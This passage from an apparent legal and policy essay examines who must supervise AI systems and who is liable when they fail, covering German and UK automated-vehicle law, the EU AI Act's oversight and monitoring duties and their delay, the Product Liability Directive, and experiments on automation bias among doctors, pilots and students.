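The objection is convincing for a consumer with a robot vacuum cleaner, who can do little more than switch it on, but less so for a hospital, which holds several of the means of control in the first table. Under the draft, an operator that had paid for harm caused by a defect could also have claimed the money back from the producer. The Commission did not adopt the Parliament's approach, and its 2022 proposals focused on producers.

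Zech would add strict liability for operators with special expertise whose main business is running digital systems. He would never apply it to consumers, who don't know enough about the risk to weigh it against the benefit. Read literally, his test covers a robotaxi company but not a hospital, whose main business is treating patients. A better test would be whether the operator has the staff and data to assess the system, which a large hospital may have but a village practice probably does not.

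### Automated driving in Germany

Germany's Road Traffic Act has set rules for dividing control between driver and system since 2017, when Germany allowed cars that drive themselves for part of a journey. While the system is driving, the driver may look away from the traffic and let go of the controls, but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system signals them to. The driver must also take over if they realise, or should realise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist.

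The second duty is harder to define. A driver reading emails would probably not notice faded lane markings, but should presumably notice a snowstorm. The driver therefore remains responsible for a little supervision even when the system has raised no alarm.

In 2021 Germany added rules for driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. A "technical supervisor", who must be human, can switch off the vehicle's autonomous driving and approve manoeuvres from a distance. If the vehicle cannot pass an obstacle under its normal rules, it may propose a way round, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The supervisor must also switch off the autonomous function when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, assess the vehicle's reports on its own condition, and contact the passengers if the vehicle has stopped itself for safety.

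The supervisor does not have to watch the road constantly, so the arrangement depends on the vehicle detecting its own limits and stopping safely. The manufacturer has to assess the risks, secure the vehicle's electronics and radio link against attack, and offer training to the people who run it. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is responsible for maintenance and for making sure somebody carries out the supervisor's tasks.

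Keepers are also strictly liable to people their vehicles injure, so a pedestrian can claim from the keeper without first finding out whether the supervisor or the software was at fault. Zech thinks this kind of liability mainly spreads risk through insurance and has little effect on accidents.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A car that needs a driver to monitor it therefore cannot pass the self-driving test, even if it does all the steering.

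Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times, and a public register records which company that is. This company, which may be the manufacturer, has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test, even if it deteriorates after sale. The vehicle must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if, for example, the vehicle commits a traffic infraction.

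Some vehicles will have a "user-in-charge", a person who may have to take over. While the car drives itself, this person is generally not liable for how it drives. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that the self-driving entity is primarily responsible for offences instead. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* places a burden of proof on anyone who relies on this immunity in a criminal case.

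A car that has to be able to hand control back does so with a "transition demand". The user-in-charge, including one with a disability, must be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to prepare and take over. The car has to keep driving safely and legally in the meantime, give a further signal when the time runs out, and deal safely with a user who has not responded. The manufacturer therefore can't assume that every user will respond in time. The user's task is also easier than under the German rule, because the car has to detect the problem.

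The government can license operators for journeys without a user-in-charge. A licensed operator would have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Both the operator and the self-driving entity should be of good repute and good financial standing. If a robotaxi stops on a level crossing, the operator has to get it moved, while the self-driving entity has to find out why it stopped there and prevent it from happening again.

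Much of this is not yet in operation. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), most of the framework still depended on secondary legislation at the end of July. The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and its consultation on the draft was due to run until 9 September 2026. The permit scheme for self-driving taxis and buses has been in force since 15 May. From 7 January 2027, a car cannot be marketed as "self-driving" unless it is officially listed or authorised as such. SHMA reports that the government plans to implement the whole Act in 2027.

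One provision already in force extends the offence of tampering with a vehicle to automated driving software. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* gives its start date as 1 January 2026. Otherwise, the insurance rules of the 2018 Act still apply alongside ordinary traffic law. Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* calls the 2018 arrangement "single insurer" cover because one policy protects both the driver and other victims.

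### When each party relies on the others

When several parties share control, each can become less careful. Suppose that the manufacturer's tests, the hospital's reviews and the doctor's reading each independently catch 80% of dangerous errors. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Each party can therefore argue that the other two already catch 96% of errors and that its own check adds little. If all three relax for this reason and each catches only 50%, they miss 12.5% of errors, about 16 times as many as before.

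One legal response is joint and several liability, which lets the injured person claim the whole amount from any liable party. Suppose a hospital and a company that runs its system remotely are both liable for €100,000, and the company had 60% of the control. Under the Parliament's draft, the hospital might pay the patient in full and then recover €60,000 from the company. If the company had gone bankrupt, the hospital would bear the whole loss. This gives the hospital good reason to choose a supplier that can pay and to ask what the supplier is doing about safety.

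The Expert Group would extend joint liability to cases where the victim cannot tell which component failed. If several companies jointly provide parts of one "commercial and technological unit", all of them would be liable once the victim proves that at least one part caused the harm in a way that triggers liability. Courts would consider whether the companies marketed the parts together, how much the parts depend on each other technically, and how exclusively they work with each other. A scanner and a diagnostic system sold as a package would probably qualify, but a hospital's scanner and its accounting software would not.

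Joint liability protects the patient better than it motivates the parties to take care, because each may expect to pay only part of the loss. Zech also warns that a distant contributor, such as a supplier of faulty data, may never be identified. The nearest operator then pays for a mistake it could not have prevented, and the supplier has less reason to be careful. For heavily connected systems, he suggests insurance that pays victims without requiring proof of which system caused the harm. The insurer, which has far more expertise than a patient, could then pursue the party at fault.

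Another solution is to make one party answerable from the start. Bertolini would hold the party best able to manage the risk strictly liable, as a "single entry point for litigation". The UK's register serves a similar purpose for regulators by identifying the company that must keep a vehicle safe. But one company can't do everything. A self-driving entity cannot clean the sensors of every privately owned car, so it needs either the owners' cooperation or cars that won't drive with dirty sensors.

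Contracts can settle such details before anything goes wrong. A hospital and a manufacturer could agree that the hospital reviews results every month and reports errors within two days, that the manufacturer announces each update two weeks ahead, and who pays if either fails. This works best between companies with similar bargaining power. A powerful manufacturer may instead insert a clause requiring doctors to verify every output, which shifts the blame to people who have neither the time nor the information to do it. The Expert Group recommends that producers have a duty to make supervision practicable, which would limit this tactic.

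## What does European Union law require?

The European Union's AI Act now includes a requirement similar to the Expert Group's idea that producers should make supervision practicable. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, the manufacturer (the "provider") must build in the means of supervision, and the operator (the "deployer") must find people to use them. These duties do not apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them to dates in 2027 and 2028. Compensation is dealt with in the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

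### Which systems are high-risk

A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. These products include lifts, toys and medical devices. A system can also be high-risk because it is used in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. A system used in one of these areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work, but the manufacturer must document its assessment that the exception applies before sale.

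The hospital's tumour system is high-risk as a medical device, since EU rules generally require an outside assessment of software that informs a diagnosis. The Act hardly applies yet to self-driving cars, because cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, which are to include similar requirements later. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved factory machinery into the same category. AI agents are often not high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones.

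Medical devices stay under the Act, but by 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people equally well. It may then limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but not the hospital's own duties in Article 26.

### Designing a system that people can supervise

Article 9 requires the manufacturer to manage risks over the system's whole life. The manufacturer must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them for proper use and foreseeable misuse, add any risks found by monitoring after sale, and take measures against them. It must also review and update this work regularly. It must try to reduce risks through design before relying on warnings. For example, if the tumour system could be built to recognise images from an unfamiliar scanner and refuse to read them, a warning in the manual about new scanners would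 probably not be enough.

Article 15, which covers accuracy and robustness, has a special rule for systems that keep learning. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the manufacturer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's errors enter its training data and lead to more errors, and must mitigate any that remain. Suppose the manufacturer keeps training the tumour system on the hospital's records. If the system misses a tumour and a doctor agrees that the scan is clear, the scan enters the records as healthy. The next round of training then teaches the system that such scans are healthy, so it misses more tumours. To reduce this risk, the manufacturer could, for instance, train only on scans whose result a biopsy or a later scan has confirmed.

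This rule does not address the more common problem of a model that stays fixed while its surroundings change. That problem falls under Article 15's broader requirement that a system perform consistently throughout its life, but the article does not specify how large a decline is too large. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, and find legal shortcomings in them.

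Article 43 lets a system that keeps learning change without a new official assessment, as long as the manufacturer planned and documented the changes at the time of the original assessment. The exemption exists because few manufacturers could afford to sell such a system if every round of learning needed a new assessment. A manufacturer's plan might look much like the rules that the AEGIS sepsis trial set in advance.

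### A person who can overrule the system

Article 14 is the central provision on supervision. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. To make this possible, the manufacturer can build measures into the system, identify measures for the operator to carry out, or do both. The people who supervise the system must have five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies these abilities to the hospital, using examples that are not themselves legal requirements.

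| What the doctor must be able to do | What the manufacturer could supply | What the hospital could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | Accuracy figures for each type of scanner | Training, and regular figures on missed tumours |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A screen that hides the output until the doctor has read the scan | Enough time to read the scan first |
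| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what "clear" means and how often it is wrong | Doctors who know the explanation |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | A simple way to record a different finding | Authority to disagree without a manager's approval |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts safely | A stop function that loses no scans | A plan for reading scans without the system |

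A doctor who signs off every scan but has no time to look at them is present but lacks most of these abilities. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) stresses that Article 14 requires a human who can override the system, not just one who is present. It also cites the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, which were open for consultation until 23 June 2026. Under the draft, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class if the reviewer cannot in fact overturn its output. The guidelines were only a draft, and they interpret Article 6, not Article 14. Still, it would be odd if a reviewer without that power satisfied Article 14 but made no difference to a system's classification under Article 6.

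Article 14 specifies how many people must check a system's output only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on such a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can lift this rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. There is no similar rule for tumour detection, so a second reading is required only if the instructions or another law require it.

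The article is also weak because it is a design rule. A manufacturer complies if its system gives doctors every means of disagreeing, even if no doctor ever does. The manufacturer must enable people to remain aware of automation bias, but does not have to prevent it. Bauer adds that an authority can easily check whether a hospital assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person could really have overruled the system.

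### The manufacturer's duties after sale

Under Article 72, the manufacturer must actively collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its life, following a written monitoring plan. The Commission was originally supposed to set a binding template for these plans, but the 2026 amendments instead require it to issue guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council justified this change by citing the need for flexibility. Without a binding template, however, a manufacturer may choose to measure the wrong thing. For example, it might track how well a model ranks patients while the model's calibration declines.

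Article 20 requires manufacturers to act on the results of this monitoring. A manufacturer with reason to consider that its system no longer meets the requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the operators. In the hospital example, the earlier complaint about the new scanner should have started this process.

Article 73 also requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to the authorities. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Manufacturers must report once they establish a link between the incident and their system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disrupted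 infrastructure.

Most of this doesn't apply to the tumour system. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the manufacturer reports physical harm under the EU's medical device rules. Those rules are stricter in that they also cover incidents that might have led to serious harm. The manufacturer could therefore have to report a missed tumour that another doctor found just in time. Article 73 would not require a report of a near miss by an AI system that helps run a power grid, although Htin's argument for reporting near misses applies equally well to it.

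### What the hospital has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the operator's duties. The hospital must take measures to ensure that its staff use the system according to the instructions. It must assign supervision to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Even a well-trained doctor arguably lacks that support if she has only 30 seconds per scan.

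To the extent that the hospital controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The hospital chose the new scanner, so it should have asked whether the system could handle the scanner's images. It must then monitor the system, following the instructions. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the market surveillance authority and the manufacturer or distributor. If a serious incident occurs, the hospital must report it immediately, first to the manufacturer.

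If these rules had been in force, the hospital would probably have breached them by changing the scanner without checking the images or the results. The doctor would not have breached the Act, because its duties bind the organisation that employs her. A self-employed doctor who bought the system would have these duties herself. The patient who checks his moles at home would have none, because the Act exempts personal use.

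A hospital that substantially modifies the system, for example by retraining it on its own patients' data in a way that the original assessment did not cover, becomes the provider of the modified version under Article 25 and takes on the manufacturer's duties. The original manufacturer must then hand over documentation, report known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing. This fits the principle that duties should follow control, but a hospital may not realise that its IT department's improvement has legally made it a manufacturer.

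### The gap between manufacturer and operator

Supervision under the Act depends on the manufacturer describing the right measures and the operator carrying them out. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise this kind of arrangement, arguing that duties based on what a provider discloses do not adequately address responsibility spread across many parties, and that AI agents worsen existing differences in information. A specific worry is that the manufacturer has detailed duties to plan for supervision, while the operator has only a weak duty to carry out the plan.

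The Act's wording only partly supports this. An operator must implement the measures, because Article 13 makes them part of the instructions and Article 26 requires the operator to follow the instructions. Article 26 also leaves the operator free to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The most natural reading is that a hospital must carry out the measures but may decide how.

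The hospital's duty is weak in other ways. The manufacturer has to document its design and complete an official assessment before it can sell the system, but nobody has to approve the hospital's staffing before the first scan. Article 26 sets no minimum time per decision and no target for how many errors the supervisors should catch. Much of what the hospital must monitor also depends on the manufacturer's instructions. If the only instruction about supervision is that "a qualified doctor should review all outputs", the hospital can comply on paper by naming a doctor. Article 14 allows a manufacturer to rely solely on measures that the operator carries out, so the main safeguard against such instructions is the priority that Article 9 gives to design.

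Official guidance may make the operator's duty more precise. The original Act required the Commission to write guidelines on the manufacturer's requirements, and the 2026 amendments added Article 26, which covers the operator's duties. The *Human oversight guideline* from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, explains Article 14, but that article covers the manufacturer's requirements.

The same problem can arise further up the supply chain. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank on a hypothetical system that ranks job applicants using another company's general-purpose model. The manufacturer of such a system is responsible for its compliance but may not be able to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. The employer then struggles to supervise a system that even the manufacturer does not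 fully understand. The paper draws on legal texts and discussions with the bank's staff, so it does not show how often this happens. The amended Act partly addresses the problem. A model's supplier must agree in writing with the manufacturer what information and technical access it will provide, and a breach can now lead to a fine.

### Fines

For most duties other than the outright bans, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and for misleading information it is €7.5 million or 1%, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the amended text. The limit is whichever amount is higher for large companies, and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A manufacturer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for neglecting Article 14, and one with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000.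 The 2026 amendments extended the lower limit to companies that have just outgrown the medium-sized category.

Article 99 lists the duties to which the 3% ceiling applies. These include the hospital's duties under Article 26 and the manufacturer's duties to meet the design requirements and correct a faulty system. The list does not name Articles 72 and 73, but member states must set penalties for any infringement of the Act. Each state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a public hospital might face a smaller fine than a private one for the same neglect, or no fine.

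### The delay

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to products such as medical devices. Amendments moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. They postponed only the chapter that contains the classification and the main duties. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, but they concern high-risk systems, so they have little to apply to until the definition of such systems takes effect.

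The European Parliament and Council justified the delay on the grounds that technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were all late. Companies would otherwise have had to comply at much greater cost, without knowing exactly what compliance meant. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the delay only postpones the problem. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, and a later date doesn't change them. The opposite objection is that patients and job applicants will have less protection in the meantime. Bauer notes that until late 2027 only contracts, if anything, can determine whether there is a capable human behind a system.

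There is a good case for delaying the manufacturer's duties, since it is hard to certify a system's robustness without an agreed way of measuring it. The case for delaying the duties in Article 26 is much weaker, because a hospital needs no European standard to give a trained doctor enough time, or to check the results after buying a scanner. The EU could have brought in these duties earlier, although the hospital would then have had to manage without instructions written for the purpose. A duty to support staff in learning about AI already applies, but the amendments weakened it by making clear that nobody has to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

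The exemption for existing systems may matter more than the delay. The Act will not apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit is sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A manufacturer that sells its first tumour system in July 2028 could keep selling it for years without meeting Article 14, and the hospitals using it would not have to comply with Article 26. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

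This exemption suits machines that stay as safe as they were when sold, but not learning systems, which can get worse without any change in design, as all four of Kopanitsa's systems did. It also gives manufacturers a reason to avoid major improvements, since these would bring the system under the Act. Medical device law has its own rules on monitoring after sale, which limit the harm for the tumour system, but no equivalent rules cover a system for sorting job applications.

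### Learning and updates under the Product Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive provides for compensation but does not require anyone to supervise a system or supply updates. Its main change is that a manufacturer's responsibility can now continue after the sale for as long as the product remains within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply software updates counts as control.

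This changes the outcome in the earlier example of the scanner that appears in 2028. If the manufacturer can still update the tumour system but does not, and a patient is harmed in 2030, the missing update is a defect. The development risk defence no longer helps, because the directive extends the relevant period beyond the sale to the time when the product was within the manufacturer's control, and everyone in the field knew about the errors by 2029. The defence might still succeed if the patient was harmed in 2028, before anyone could have known. The answer could also differ between countries, because states may exclude the defence under certain conditions.

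If the manufacturer supplies the update and the hospital fails to install it, the failure counts as beyond the manufacturer's control under the directive's preamble. The patient would then have to seek compensation from the hospital, whose liability depends on national law. The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to deal with problems of evidence in such claims, but withdrew it in February 2025, as Bauer recounts.

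Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes, even if the product learned it after sale. Learning or a major update can also change a system so much that it counts as substantially modified, and the preamble treats it as newly put on the market when the change occurs. A claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, but a substantial modification starts a new period. If someone else makes the modification outside the original manufacturer's control, that person becomes liable as a manufacturer. A hospital that retrains its system could therefore take on the manufacturer's role under both laws.

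Products already on the market by 9 December 2026 stay under the old directive, unless a later modification is substantial enough to make them new products. Member states have until the same date to write the new rules into national law, including those on disclosure and presumptions of defect. Germany's government approved a bill to do this in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there cannot sue a private manufacturer on the basis of the new directive alone, but the courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

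## Can people supervise AI systems well enough to meet the duty?

Under the AI Act, the hospital's doctor must be able to notice when the tumour system is wrong and overrule it. A court deciding a negligence claim would expect something similar. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people can do this, first with pilots and later with doctors.

### Why better systems are harder to supervise

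Suppose the tumour system gets one scan in 50 wrong, and the doctor catches 80% of its errors. In 1,000 scans the system makes 20 errors and four get past her. A new version gets only one scan in 1,000 wrong, but after weeks of correct outputs the doctor catches only 20% of the errors. Patients are safer, because 0.8 errors per 1,000 scans now get through instead of four. But her checks now prevent only 0.2 errors per 1,000 scans, down from 16. If each check costs €10, the cost of preventing one error has risen from €625 to €50,000.

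The bigger danger is drift, when a change in conditions makes the system less accurate. If a new scanner raises the error rate to one in 20, the system will make 50 errors in 1,000 scans. A doctor who catches 20% of them will miss 40, whereas she would have missed ten when she caught 80%.

Her rate might fall for several reasons. People who search for something rare are more likely to miss it, which *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calls the low-prevalence effect. Attention also declines during long periods of passive watching. Htin gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021. The device controlling engine power malfunctioned, but the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes, and they could not recover once the autopilot disengaged.

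Supervisors can also lose their skills. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI nudge you or tell you what to do* warns that a loan officer who gets used to AI recommendations may struggle with unusual applications when the system gives no advice. This is hard for an employer to notice. Bauer points out that the output doesn't show whether a person could step in, so as long as the system is right, a doctor who could do its work signs the same reports as one who couldn't.

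### Lapses of attention and automation bias

Supervisors can fail because they stop paying attention. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its safety driver was streaming a television show. Supervisors may also trust a machine despite seeing evidence that they shouldn't, which is called automation bias. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which people in a simulated fire followed a robot instead of using a clearly marked exit, although the robot had malfunctioned earlier.

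*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines two kinds of error that automation bias leads to in clinical work. A commission error is following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, a doctor makes an omission error by overlooking a visible tumour after the tumour system marks the scan "clear".

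Lapses in attention and bias toward the system's output need different remedies. An alarm can bring a driver's eyes back to the road, but it will not help a doctor who has studied the scan and still agrees with the system's wrong output.

### Experiments with doctors

In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (2023), Wang, Ding and colleagues asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn knee ligament on 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI diagnosis and once without. The researchers had shown the clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes and told them not to rely on it completely.

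With the AI, the clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, but they still made 290 errors in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the clinician, who had been right without it, also gave a wrong answer. The researchers attributed these 132 errors to automation bias.

That percentage is a share of the remaining errors, and it looks large partly because the AI had removed so many others. Automation bias affected only 1.7% of all readings, while the AI corrected a clinician's mistake in 10.4%. When clinicians who had read a scan correctly on their own were shown a wrong diagnosis by the AI, they went wrong about 24% of the time, which is a more useful figure for assessing supervision. Some of those errors might have happened anyway, since scans the AI gets wrong are probably harder to read. But when the AI was right, clinicians who had been right on their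 own went wrong in only about 0.4% of cases.

The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them. This is a problem for Article 14 of the AI Act, which relies on supervisors staying aware of their own automation bias.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated mammograms much less accurately when the suggestions they received were wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The suggestions were simulated, so the experiment measures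 how doctors respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real product would mislead them.

The effort it takes to disagree with an AI system also affects how well people supervise it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. A hospital therefore encourages its doctors to agree with the AI if its software accepts "clear" with one click but requires a written explanation for any other finding.

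Some researchers suspect that experiments exaggerate the problem. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field, whereas many of the others paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's output. That may explain part of the difference, but the knee and mammogram experiments both used clinicians reading the kind of images they might see at work.

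### When people ignore good advice

A supervisor can also fail by rejecting correct outputs. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) builds an economic model of users who trust an algorithm too much, but it also cites evidence that radiologists underuse AI predictions. In another study it cites, child-protection workers changed their decisions when they had an algorithm's risk score, but showed no significant automation bias or aversion to the algorithm.

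Making people less likely to follow incorrect AI advice does not necessarily make them less likely to reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The rate of automation bias (following incorrect AI advice) was 3.9% among cadets and 9.0% among the public. Yet the cadets were apparently no less reluctant than the public to follow correct advice. A test of supervision that counts only missed errors would rate the cadets highly without measuring how often they ignored correct advice.

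*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports that a review of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and they occurred where the AI was better than the people. But in the knee study, clinicians using the AI did better than either did alone, with the AI alone right on about 91% of the scans.

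### Does accountability improve checking?

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (*Check the box!*, 2023) tested the effect of something close to a legal duty. They asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. Three of the ratings for each job were wrong. Some participants read that data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, and that they were responsible for the decision and would have to answer questions about their reasons. Others read a warning that similar systems make errors, and a control group read neither message.

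The people who had read about their legal duty felt more responsible than the control group but did not check significantly more. Those who had read the warning about errors checked more, opening about 15 pages of detailed information in the first task, compared with eight in the control group. They did not choose better applicants, but the task was easy, and every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five.

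This result is discouraging for lawmakers, because the message about responsibility resembles one a hospital might send its staff to comply with the AI Act. But the participants were students who did not risk damages or dismissal, and people whose careers are at stake may react differently.

Experiments with professional pilots were not much more encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that making pilots accountable in simulated flights had no significant effect on their performance. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and commercial pilots who themselves felt accountable for how they used the automation verified it more often and made fewer errors. But careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not prove that feeling accountable makes people check more. Kupfer and colleagues mention an earlier flight-simulator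 study in which holding people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy did reduce automation bias.

Paying people for correct answers had a clearer effect when they also learned immediately whether they were right. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 450 people logic puzzles and an optional chatbot that was secretly set to give wrong answers to some of the puzzles. About half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and got immediate feedback.

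| Measure | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without the chatbot | 42% | 64% |
| Correct answers when the chatbot was right | 69% | 81% |
| Correct answers when the chatbot was wrong | 31% | 46% |
| Rejection of wrong advice by people who opened the chatbot | 20% | 42% |
| Acceptance of correct advice by people who opened the chatbot | 88% | 92% |

The bonus and feedback more than doubled how often participants rejected wrong advice. But people who had them still did much worse with a faulty chatbot than with none, so the main effect may have been that they tried harder in general. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. A doctor may not learn for months that she missed a tumour, so she faces the threat of liability without the immediate feedback these participants received.

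Pressure could also lead supervisors to reject advice indiscriminately or delay decisions. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla argue in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people under greater accountability analyse information more critically, so they may judge a good algorithm's flaws more harshly. Shaw and Nave's participants did not react this way, since they also accepted slightly more of the correct advice. However, their bonus rewarded every correct answer equally, while liability can punish one kind of error more than another. A doctor who fears a lawsuit over a missed tumour, but not over an unnecessary biopsy, has a reason to override any "clear" result she is unsure about.

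There is less evidence on delay. Kupfer and colleagues stopped each task after ten minutes, so their experiment could not show whether worried supervisors would take much longer. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), an experiment on how accountability for AI errors affects reliance, is due to run until December 2027.

The evidence that accountability makes individuals check better is mixed. It seems to help more when it concerns how people decide. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people performed better when they were responsible for their decision process, but not when they were responsible for the outcome. This favours specific duties, such as recording a reading before opening the system's output, over general reminders that the doctor is responsible. But these experiments tested individuals, not organisations. A hospital that has to pay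 for missed tumours can hire more doctors or change the software, which none of the participants could do.

### The supervisor who takes the blame

If people cannot reliably supervise a system, a duty to supervise it may mainly determine whom to blame. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

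Htin applies the idea to the Uber crash. The software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, but public and legal attention focused on the driver. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Social workers who use risk scores can be accused of ignoring the data if they override a score and a child dies, or of enforcing bias if they follow a biased score.

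In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues, according to Wilson and colleagues, that these policies rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and so let agencies buy flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. If Green is right, requiring a supervisor could leave the public worse off than having no rule, because an agency might not dare to use the algorithm without a supervisor.

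*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can feel responsible even when they have little control. In its experiment, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Depending on their group, support software left them six, four, two or one of the six possible actions, and they had up to seven seconds to choose. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

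People with only one available action felt less responsible for the drone crash, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. An employer could exploit this by adding a second button that achieves nothing. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and doubt that they should satisfy the AI Act. Having a real choice did not make the drone safer in this task. People with one option made the most accurate decisions, because the software always left the right action available until the last emergency.

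One reply to these criticisms is that the duty should require the organisation to make supervision workable. Htin argues that an operator should count as negligent if it puts a person in charge of a system without designing the job around human abilities. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly treats oversight first as a problem of organisational design and then as one of interface design.

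The AI Act only partly supports this reply. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether Article 14, which leaves awareness of automation bias to the manufacturer alone, fits the causes that psychologists have found. For example, a warning on the manufacturer's screen can't help much if the hospital gives its doctors too little time.

Placing the duty on the organisation answers Elish's criticism better than Green's. It moves the blame to a party that can change the conditions in which people supervise the system, but people may not supervise it well enough under any conditions. If a hospital tries several arrangements and its doctors still miss most of the system's errors, it should stop counting their supervision as a safeguard. It would then have to control the risk in another way or stop using the system for that decision.

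### Measures that improve supervision

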